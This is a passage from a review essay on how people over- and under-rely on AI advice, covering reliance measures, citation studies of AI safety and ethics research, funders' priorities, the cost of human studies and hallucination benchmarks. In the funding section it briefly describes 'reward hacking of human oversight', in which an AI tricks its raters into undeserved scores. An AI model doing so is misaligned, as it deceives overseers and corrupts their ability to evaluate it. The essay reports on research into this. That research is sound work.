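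Guo, Wu and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows why the distinction is useful. Participants answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. By both estimates of the benchmark, most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations would therefore help more if they showed where the AI is likely to fail, while a general warning to trust it less would achieve little.

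Other tasks call for the opposite remedy. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people managed 51%, barely better than guessing. They could have gained a lot just by taking more of the AI's advice. When people classified book reviews, they were 88% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate, so only getting better at telling good advice from bad would have helped much.

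The framework also separates two effects of the two-step procedure. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction relied on the AI at a level closer to the rational one than people who saw the prediction immediately, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI.

Kong and colleagues connect both losses to the errors that economists study. In their model, reliance loss comes from giving the AI the wrong weight, and discrimination loss comes from failing to notice that the AI's evidence overlaps with one's own.

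For a given payoff rule and benchmark, the framework resolves the contradiction between the first two verdicts, because a person's overall reliance can't be both too high and too low. It also leaves the 40 cases where the person and the AI were both wrong out of the measure of reliance, because the person had no choice between two different answers.

The framework can't determine k, because researchers have to supply the payoff rule. With a sensitivity of 1.18, the rational person follows the AI in about 93% of disagreements when k is 1 and in none of them once k passes about 6. Like the other fields' measures, the framework needs a correct answer to every question, and people can disagree about what "correct" means. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, want to use signal detection to study how well people notice unfair outputs as well as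 inaccurate ones, but researchers would first have to choose a standard of fairness. Under a different standard, some of the AI's 900 right answers could count as errors.

Safety researchers would also object to dropping the 40 shared mistakes, because a reviewer is especially likely to miss an error they would have made themselves. A payoff rule can penalize a rare, severe error heavily, but only if the error appears in the data. If an AI makes such an error once in 10,000 cases, a test with 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none.

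## What publication and citation records show

Publication records show who writes papers together, which earlier works they cite and which words they use. Several research groups have used these records to look for divisions in AI research, and have found large ones. But most of these studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, the study of present-day harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They barely cover human factors and economics, so their headline numbers are less directly relevant to reliance failures than they may seem.

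### What each kind of record can measure

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authorship and citations, offers several ways to measure how far apart two fields are. Co-authorship is the strictest because it shows that people worked together. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations for this reason, and because citations are a noisy sign of what authors have taken from a paper. But co-authorship doesn't capture how much people can learn from a field without writing a paper with anyone in it.

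Citations record which earlier work authors acknowledge, but not whether they use its concepts in the same way. For example, an economist could cite a human factors paper on "automation bias" and then measure something else under the same name.

Co-citation links two works whenever a later paper cites both. If enough papers do so, the works form a cluster. The cluster shows which works researchers regard as related, but not why, since a paper may cite two works to argue that one of them is wrong.

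Keyword counts are the easiest method to run on tens of thousands of papers, but they miss papers that don't use the chosen words. An abstract about judges who override an algorithm, for example, may never mention "AI", "users" or "trust". Some researchers instead ask a language model to sort the papers, which helps with ambiguous words. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that "alignment" can mean lining up two images as well as matching an AI's goals to human values. But the language model still applies a definition that the researchers wrote.

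### Who studies trust in AI

Of these studies, the one by Benk and colleagues comes closest to mapping research on reliance. They searched five databases for work published between 2000 and 2023, screened 15,144 records, and arrived at 1,156 articles on trust in AI.

Technology-focused fields produced 57.8% of these articles, business and economics 3.4%, and human factors and ergonomics 3.0%. Yet most of the ten most-cited works in the articles came from human factors, so that field supplied much of the theory for articles from other fields. Lee and See's review is the most cited, appearing in the references of 25.9% of the articles, and 10.0% cite Parasuraman and Riley's typology.

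Human factors' 3.0% share depends partly on how fields are classified. Benk and colleagues count HCI, which accounts for another 14.8%, as a technology-focused field. Combining it with human factors gives nearly 18%. Their review also excludes automated machinery because traditional automation doesn't learn. That is reasonable in a review of AI, but it leaves out much of the research on cockpits and control rooms for which human factors is best known.

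A citation rate of 25.9% is high for a single work, but about three-quarters of the articles measure trust in AI without citing Lee and See. The most-cited article in the collection, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced a way of explaining a model's predictions. Benk and colleagues observe that Ribeiro's group never defined trust. Ribeiro's group asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or recorded which of several models they chose. Under Lee and See's distinction, choosing a model is closer to reliance than to trust.

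Benk and colleagues also mapped which journals and conferences researchers cite together, and found three main clusters. The best-connected member of the "human factors and ergonomics" cluster is the journal *Human Factors*. The "computer science" cluster contains conferences such as CHI. The "management, technology and economics" cluster includes *Computers in Human Behavior* and the *Academy of Management Review*. Benk and colleagues describe this last cluster's outlets, despite the cluster's name, as covering how people interact with computer systems, with applications to business, marketing and management.

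Experiments like Agarwal and colleagues' would probably not have qualified for the collection anyway, because they measure reliance but not trust. The small share for business and economics is therefore poor evidence about how much economists study reliance. The lack of an AI safety cluster is also poor evidence about how much AI safety researchers study it, because they don't usually measure trust either.

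### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, covering 2020 to 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 216 keywords, then had a language model remove papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

Among 4,564 authors with more than one paper, each assigned to a side by the keywords in their papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people on the same side. If the sides were about equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

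Some of that gap comes from the method, because the same papers determine both an author's label and the author's collaborators. When six people write a safety paper, it makes all six more likely to get the safety label and creates 15 links between them. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or the links. But shuffling also removes this connection between labels and links, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% the connection explains.

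The authors were also less specialised than the figure implies, since 51.0% of them had papers that matched keywords from both lists. Someone who writes only safety papers can't, by definition, share a paper with someone who writes only ethics papers, so all collaboration across the divide must involve people who have written both kinds.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors they could connect through a chain of at most five collaborations. They could connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field. Ethics researchers were, if anything, slightly better connected to safety researchers than to each other.

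They warn that the links between safety and ethics depend on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. The dependence mostly reflects a few prolific people who connect everyone in the network, and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 research labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field, and separately on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They counted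 a paper as "disengagement" if it scored below 3 on both scales, and 95.4% of papers did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper counts as disengaged if it merely doesn't discuss the other field. Someone who proposes a fairer way to score loan applications has little reason to discuss runaway AI. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did mention the other field, usually in passing. It is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual without knowing how often authors in other neighbouring fields discuss each other's work.

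The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are a weaker check on the model. They checked only 100 of the nearly 3,400 papers in the disengaged group. If the model had missed engagement in 3% of that group, the engaged group would grow from 163 papers to more than 260. Even then, over 92% of papers would remain disengaged, so the broad finding would hold.

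Work that combined the two fields often concerned human values. About a quarter of the papers that seriously combined safety and ethics dealt with reward modelling, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Evaluators' mistakes can enter a model's training through reward modelling, so both fields have an interest in how reliable those evaluators are.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's lists of risks for each field split up reliance failures, with emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics and sycophancy under safety. A person's reliance on a chatbot that always agrees with them would belong in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that researchers in both fields want explanations that help people calibrate their trust in AI, much as Lee and See recommended for automation in 2004.

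### How often safety papers study people

Silva and Oduro tested whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to classify them by title and abstract. The model identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. None of the safety papers names a Black community in its title or abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

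| Method or evidence | Share of safety papers | Share of ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

One paper can use several methods, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The 1.1% for human studies is about 24 safety papers in six years. Silva and Oduro classified 113 papers as mainly about scalable oversight. Even if all 24 were among them, nearly four in five of the 113 would not include a human study.

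The true share of safety research that studies people is probably higher. Researchers may test a method on people without mentioning it in the abstract. The comparison above also leaves out Silva and Oduro's separate category for human evaluation, which could cover people who rate a model's answers.

The choice of conferences matters more. Silva and Oduro excluded journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, along with HCI conferences such as CHI. They found only 28 papers on controlling AI systems, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities and preventing biological attacks, although these are among AI safety's best-known subjects. They conclude that the field's published research rarely addresses the catastrophes its researchers warn about. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often release work as preprints and blog posts. The conferences may therefore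 be a poor place to look for this work, and possibly for safety experiments on people too.

The comparison with ethics is more reliable than either field's percentage, because most of these problems affect both. Ethics researchers studied people almost ten times as often. About a third of the ethics papers came from specialist ethics conferences, where human studies may be more welcome, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

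There are many studies of people using AI. In *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2025) assembled 31,741 open-access papers with empirical findings on the subject, and they report that more than 10,000 papers on human-AI interaction appeared in 2025 alone. Many of these will have nothing to do with reliance, because the collection covers topics from recommendation systems to companion chatbots. It probably also misses some research on reliance, because the search required a term such as "machine learning" or "chatbot". "Algorithm" or "automation" alone was not enough, which could exclude economists' work on bail and older human factors experiments.

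### Searches for lost skills

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI researchers neglect addiction and loss of skill as consequences of relying too heavily on AI. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2022 and 2025, and looked through AI companies' documentation. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, only 10 concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health. Over the whole period, they found two papers on addiction and none on loss of skill.

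The zero depends on a short list of search terms. To find work on deskilling, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". They listed "over-reliance", with a hyphen, under addiction, and had no term for automation bias. The search could therefore completely miss a paper on "overreliance" or "appropriate reliance". They had too many papers to check the results by hand, and they present the results as general trends.

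Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true total would be about 100, or one paper in 180. Research on these threats is almost certainly rare at the conferences searched, but it may be more common elsewhere. For instance, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is medical research, so a search of machine-learning conferences would miss it.

The gap may have causes other than disciplinary boundaries. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that AI researchers favour harms they can identify in a text or an image, such as violent or sexual content. Loss of skill develops in a person over time and cannot be seen in any single chatbot answer. They offer this explanation as an impression, not a finding, but it is plausible, and it would make deskilling hard to study in any field.

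### How definitions change the counts

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. Silva and Oduro's model gave the same label to 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, but to only 27.3% of the 1,882 they had classed as safety. It placed 31.0% of those safety papers under reliability and explanation, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics.

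The difference comes from how each study defines safety. Roytburg and Miller include research on making models robust and measuring their uncertainty. Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition, based on AI companies' own safety policies, which centres on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard, using their own keywords, found that about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025 concerned safety, roughly twice Silva and Oduro's share for the same year.

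A narrow definition can exclude reliance failures before anyone starts counting. A doctor who accepts a faulty diagnosis from an aligned AI has not misused it or lost control of it, and the result is not a catastrophe in the sense used in safety policies. A paper about that doctor would not count as safety under Silva and Oduro's definition, and might count as ethics or as neither. They acknowledge a similar problem with race, since their definitions send most work on social bias to ethics. They therefore also checked how often safety papers mention race and where researchers publish work on race, but nobody has done the same for reliance.

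The other collections have their own entry requirements, which a paper on overreliance might or might not meet.

| Study | What a paper on overreliance would need to be counted |
|---|---|
| Benk and colleagues | A measure of trust as well as reliance, and a system described as AI or a robot |
| Roytburg and Miller | A keyword on some other subject, such as "explainability" or "human autonomy", because none of the 216 refers to reliance or automation bias |
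| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Publication at one of two ethics conferences, or a place in the safety collection |
| Silva and Oduro | Publication at one of ten conferences, and a main focus on frontier AI risks or on harm to people and groups |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Publication at a conference they searched, and a listed word such as "over-reliance" or "deskill" |

A study like the Guangzhou trial would probably fail all five tests, because it measured diagnoses instead of trust and was published as medical research. The low counts therefore can't show that few people study reliance. They are better evidence that such research seldom appears at the main machine-learning conferences or under the name of safety.

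### Citations between related areas

None of these studies compares AI safety, human factors and economics with one another. Three of them compare safety with ethics, Benk and colleagues map research on trust, and Chalkidis and Søgaard compare topics within AI research. Shen and colleagues' review of alignment is broader, but its papers come from HCI, language processing and machine learning, not economics.

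Some papers draw on work from other disciplines. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite Lee and See's review, and Agarwal and colleagues relate their results to psychologists' work on algorithm aversion. Benk and colleagues found that researchers often cite a 2018 article by Dietvorst and colleagues alongside recent work on explaining AI decisions. These examples show that some ideas reach other disciplines, but there are too few of them to establish how often this happens.

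Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, developed a method for finding groups of papers that cite each other less than expected. They applied it to explainable AI, which aims to make AI decisions understandable to people, using 20,604 papers and the 306,668 citations between them. They grouped the papers by citation patterns, so the groups reflected what researchers read rather than which keywords they used. They then predicted how often each pair of groups should cite each other, given how similar their texts and their other citations were, and looked for pairs that cited each other far less than predicted.

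The prediction supplies the baseline missing from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 95.4%. Unlike a simple count, it also distinguishes groups that don't cite each other because they study different things from groups that study the same thing and still don't cite each other. Cunningham and Greene found several gaps of the second kind, including some between groups that used computer vision on medical images. A search by topic would have merged those groups and hidden the gaps between them.

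Citation records show that recent research on explainable AI makes limited use of older work in psychology, statistics and computer science, although the subject grew out of all three. Even groups with similar interests differed in how much they used it. Researchers working on hate speech and gender bias cited the older methods less than those working on discrimination and fairness more generally.

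Isolation may have practical drawbacks. One of the most isolated groups used AI to diagnose COVID-19 from chest images. Cunningham and Greene cite a review in which Roberts and colleagues found that flawed methods made all the systems they examined unfit for clinical use. But researchers rushing during a pandemic might have made the same mistakes even if they had read more widely.

For research on reliance, the obvious groups to test for cross-citation would be economists who study automation neglect and HCI researchers who study underreliance. The two failures overlap so much that a low rate of citation between the groups would be hard to explain by a difference in subject. Papers would need to be chosen by what participants did, such as accepting or rejecting advice, because a search for either field's terms would mostly find that field's own papers.

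## What funders pay for and what human studies cost

Few AI safety papers report studies of people, although some AI safety funders explicitly name overreliance and underreliance and ask for experiments with people. These funders offer most of their money for research on AI systems themselves. Studies of people can also be slow and expensive, and AI companies hold most of the records of how people use their products.

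### Reliance failures in calls for proposals

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a fund called *The Alignment Project* with other governments, philanthropic funders and AI companies. The institute sets out two goals in *Our priority research areas*, and both concern what AI systems do. One is to stop them from carrying out dangerous actions, and the other is to design systems that don't attempt them.

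The fund's questions for psychologists are much closer to research on reliance. In *Cognitive Science*, the institute asks how to keep people's systematic errors out of a model's training. One question is whether raters ignore their AI assistants or follow them "slavishly", compared with the best policy given each assistant's accuracy. This covers both underreliance and overreliance, and economists use much the same comparison.

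The institute wants experiments in which people rate, debate or audit AI work. It is also interested in auditors who have to catch rare failures in a stream of work that is "nearly all fine". Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, but the institute cites none of the human factors experiments on it.

An earlier UK programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, excluded work on the models themselves. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, from the UK AI Security Institute, includes mapping over- and under-reliance on AI. The institute says systemic overreliance occurs when many users or infrastructure companies act on wrong outputs, or are unprepared for an AI system to become unavailable. By this definition, a hospital that followed only correct advice could still be overrelying if it had no plan for an outage, and the usual accuracy measures would not detect the problem. The institute says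 systemic underreliance could also occur but does not elaborate.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research (2025) covers human error more narrowly. The US grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas, including "reward hacking of human oversight", in which an AI tricks its raters into giving it scores it doesn't deserve. Its longer guide cites Wen and colleagues' experiment, which is now in doubt, as preliminary evidence that training can teach models to do this. The concern is that a model will learn from people's mistakes, so a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a finished model would probably fall outside this area.

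The grant-maker marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, but not this one. It also acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

The table below compares these programmes and adds the Challenge Fund, which the institute describes in *Grants*. The totals for the two smaller UK programmes come from Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* and a UK government press release.

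| Programme | Total | Size of each grant | Reliance errors in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Following or ignoring AI assistance too much, as one question among many |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | Overreliance and underreliance, as one example among many |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | None in the overview |
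| Open Philanthropy's technical call | About $40 million | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | Mistakes by people who rate AI outputs |

### Who received the money

Funders can name a failure in a call for proposals without ending up paying for research on it. The UK institute chose 20 of more than 300 applications for its Systemic Safety Grants. *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winners, and none of the project titles mentions reliance, though the projects include work on how automation affects operators' skills and on the oversight of language models in clinics. Titles are weak evidence of what researchers will measure, and the list doesn't show whether reviewers rejected proposals on reliance or received very few.

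The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications and funded 60. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, for example, will use the economics of rules, incentives and information to study how to align and control AI. They plan to model how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, which is a different question from how much weight users give its advice. Economists can therefore join an AI safety programme without using their field's measures of reliance.

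Other grants do pay for studies of people, but often to measure how much AI helps them. In its funding call *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs* (the large language models behind chatbots), Open Philanthropy suggested randomised trials of whether AI makes people more productive. It closed the call after awarding $2 million. Open Philanthropy says one award, of $54,650, paid for trials of how a model's scale affects people's performance.

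A companion call for proposals funded benchmarks. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* records a $1.7 million grant for a single test of how well AI can do scientific research, nearly as much as the whole programme on real-world impacts. Open Philanthropy had warned applicants to the impacts programme that it was more likely to reject their proposals.

A productivity trial can also miss reliance failures, because an aid can improve people's overall performance even when they follow its mistakes, as in Skitka's flying task.

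AI companies also fund some of this work. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, about a fifth of the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists recipients of its AI Safety Fund in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to Morgan State University to compare people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. Another went to a company running a "human uplift" study, which measures how much AI increases what people can do. When the task in such a study is an attack, a participant who follows bad advice makes the AI look less dangerous, so researchers have little reason to record this as a failure.

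All of these are AI safety funders, so their budgets don't show how much money reliance research receives overall. Human factors researchers have had other backers for decades, including NASA.

### The cost of studying people

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about why they do or don't study people. The study recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 did "sociotechnical" work (which includes HCI and psychology), 25 worked on governance (which groups economists with lawyers and policy specialists), and 10 worked on philosophy and ethical theory.

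Lack of time was the biggest barrier overall, with an average rating of 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Technical and sociotechnical researchers rated several other barriers differently.

| Barrier to studying people | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust | 1.1 | 1.1 |
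| Uncertainty about how to do them | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Difficulty with ethics rules | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The technical researchers were no more likely than the sociotechnical ones to say that doubts about human studies held them back, but they were much less sure how to run them and had more trouble with ethics rules. Practical help might therefore achieve more than arguments about the value of these studies.

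Technical researchers valued human studies somewhat less than sociotechnical researchers did when Bo and colleagues asked about specific risks. They described four risks, including the loss of programming skills and human extinction, and asked people to rate ways of studying each. For severe risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also preferred methods involving people, but by 0.32 points less. For human extinction, the estimates imply that technical researchers rated both kinds of method about equally.

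One interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a neuroscience-based study of human-AI interaction estimated to cost $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are two people's estimates, from opposite ends of the range. A large benchmark can cost far more than $1,000, as the $1.7 million grant shows. Online experiments can cost far less than $300,000. The HCI experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, so paying each one $10 would cost about $3,000.

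Experts make human studies expensive. The eight pathologists in Guangzhou made 10,528 diagnoses, half with AI and half without. At $10 a case, the figure Agarwal and colleagues used for a radiologist's time, the diagnoses would cost about $105,000. That cost may help explain why most of the HCI experiments used novices. Experts are also hard to recruit. Several of the interviewees who worked on health had trouble reaching medical specialists or patients, and another researcher had to recruit repeatedly after scammers posed as qualified participants.

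Human studies are also slow. One interviewee described a colleague running a large human study who wanted to return to benchmarks, which produce a good result in a few months. Another said that fieldwork might take ten times as long and produce a smaller study. Developers update models so often that a study may describe an old version by the time it is published. Outdated models matter less for research on how people weigh advice, since experiments from the 1990s still inform work on today's AI.

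Ethics review adds to the delay at universities, but having no review board can be worse. Interviewees at companies and non-profits said that not having one made it harder to study people, especially in risky settings. A policy manager at one non-profit got around this by funding fellowships for university students.

Some of the pressure comes from colleagues. One interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects. A doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared others would dismiss them as women's work.

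The survey probably understates resistance to human research, because people who dislike it had less reason to take part. Only seven participants worked in industry. Bo and colleagues all do human research, and they recommend more funding for it.

### What companies and universities publish

AI companies have far more users to study than any university does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines what these companies publish, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

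The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly concern a model before its release. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for eight topics that matter after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered any of them.

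The universities published 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, but about six times as many on medical settings (53 to 9) and on misinformation (53 to 8). The companies published nearly as many papers as the universities on factual and coding errors (24 to 28). This pattern is consistent with companies studying the failures that customers notice and complain about.

These figures don't measure research on reliance. The search terms for the eight topics don't include reliance, trust or automation bias, so a study of doctors who accept wrong diagnoses would count only if its title or abstract included a word such as "clinician" or "hospital". The figures also can't separate research that companies never did from research they kept private. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was withholding work from competitors.

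Companies have published more about their users since Strauss and colleagues' data ended. Sharma and colleagues analysed a week of Claude conversations from nine months later, and Bo and colleagues cite other recent company studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT and of how AI affects learning.

Even so, the companies' choices may influence other researchers. The companies had fewer than half as many papers as the universities, but their papers had 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for the universities' papers.

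### Competing explanations

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Companies have a reason not to publicise evidence that their products mislead people. But that doesn't fully explain the gaps, because the share of research on problems after release was only two percentage points higher at universities than at companies.

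Control of data could explain why both shares are low. Companies have detailed logs but little reason to publish their findings. University researchers are freer to publish but must rely on incident reports and limited collections of chats. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to company data. This is a reasonable response to the problem they describe, but an unsurprising one, since they work for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies and their funders include the Sloan Foundation and the Omidyar Network.

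Regulation may also affect which studies get funded. Strauss and colleagues note that drugs, cars and aircraft face independent testing and mandatory disclosure, while AI in general has no equivalent requirements. When a regulator demands evidence about how people use a product, someone has to pay for it, which could help explain why so much reliance research is on cockpits and clinics. But pilots and doctors also do work with answers that researchers can check, so researchers may study them more because reliance is easier to measure there.

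Cost alone can't explain the differences between fields. Technical and sociotechnical researchers reported similar shortages of money and participants, yet the sociotechnical researchers studied people significantly more often. Their training may have taught them to, or people who want to study other people may choose sociotechnical fields. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

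A field's culture could also affect what its funders support. In a 2023 paper, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share ideas about which problems matter and what counts as knowledge. They trace its ideas partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions help hold the community together. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed's group among critics who argue that these ties have made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

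Open Philanthropy admitted that its list reflected its evaluators' expertise, which fits this account. The Alignment Project fits it less well, since it sought out economists and psychologists. Bo and colleagues cite the project as a fund whose technical framing discourages proposals for human research. Their criticism is fair of its two overall goals, but its detailed requests include experiments with people.

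None of this shows that money causes a field to count some failures and ignore others. The people who define a field's problems often help write its calls for proposals. The UK institute based many of its questions about human raters on Irving and Askell's 2019 paper, and Irving has since worked at the institute. So funding and research would partly match even if the money changed nobody's plans.

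A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly lost. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, which leaves about 40 unsuccessful finalists. If the winners later ran many more human studies than the unsuccessful finalists who had proposed similar work, that would be evidence that funding made a difference. But the sample is small, and some unsuccessful finalists will have found money elsewhere.

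### Specialisation and undone science

There is a good case for letting each field fund the kind of work it knows. Evaluators can better judge proposals in their own area, and correcting a model can help all of its users at once, while training has to be repeated for each new group. Bo and colleagues don't want every AI safety researcher to study people, and they warn against "human-washing", the superficial use of human participants to make research look valid. One of their interviewees considered many trials of human-AI interaction badly designed, and more studies by people without the right training could add to the number.

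Specialisation causes trouble when no funder covers a problem. Scott Frickel, David Hess and other sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that goes unfunded or ignored although people outside the field, such as campaigners or patients, would find it useful. Research on how well people rely on AI for legal and medical advice in everyday life is a candidate, though there is too much research on reliance as a whole for the term to fit the entire subject. When it launched the Systemic Safety Grants, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that public bodies lacked usage data and standard measures of appropriate reliance in these areas. Two governance specialists told Bo and colleagues much the same about evidence for AI policy in general.

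Access to company data would solve only part of this problem. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics see limited samples and that accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection to encourage companies to take part. But a chat log seldom records what a doctor would have decided without the AI or what happened to the patient. Underreliance is especially hard to find in logs because someone who ignores good advice may just close the window. Researchers would need to combine the logs with hospital records and judgments that doctors made before seeing the AI's answer, and collecting those judgments means paying for a human study.

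## Which benchmarks and incident counts exist

Most AI benchmarks test a model on its own, so they measure how often it is wrong but not how often people believe it. A few come closer to measuring reliance, usually by having one AI model play the user and another grade the conversation. Incident databases describe harm to real people but rarely include cases where someone ignored good advice.

### How a failure becomes a benchmark

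To turn a failure into a benchmark, researchers need the same inputs for every model, a rule for scoring the outputs, and a test cheap enough to repeat for each new model. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, did this for hallucination in *AA-Omniscience*. A model hallucinates when it gives a false answer instead of declining to answer.

They used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The agent rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case by adding the court and the year. Each model answers from memory, without web search, after an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the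 scores are:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

One run per model is enough, because ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical scores. This makes it easy to compare many models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version from October, had results for 86 models at launch.

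The scoring rule still involves a choice. The index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, and treats a refusal as neutral. A model that refused every question would therefore score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

### What the hallucination rate counts

Reported hallucination rates differed widely in the fall of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, on a revised set of questions, it reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

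A hallucination rate of 51% means that the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partial answer, to 51% of the questions it failed to get right, not 51% of all questions. A model that gets 68% of questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong on 16% of all questions. A model that gets 20% right and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest is also wrong on 16%, but its hallucination rate is 20% instead of 50%.

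The rate also leaves out whether users believe the wrong answers. Suppose one chatbot answers 5% of questions wrong and its users believe 90% of those wrong answers, while another answers 10% wrong but its users believe only 30% of them. The first misleads users on 4.5 of every 100 questions and the second on 3, but the first would look safer on a test of the models alone.

How much people rely on an AI's answer can depend on its wording. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment called Rel-A.I., in which Zhou and colleagues showed 50 people the beginning of an AI's answer and had them choose whether to rely on the full answer or look up the answer themselves. On college mathematics questions, participants relied on the AI 90.1% of the time when it sounded very sure and 14.6% of the time when it sounded unsure.

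### What changes when a person is involved

Reliance is harder to benchmark because the result depends on the person, the task and when the test takes place. Researchers can't standardize what users type the way they standardize the questions they give to models.

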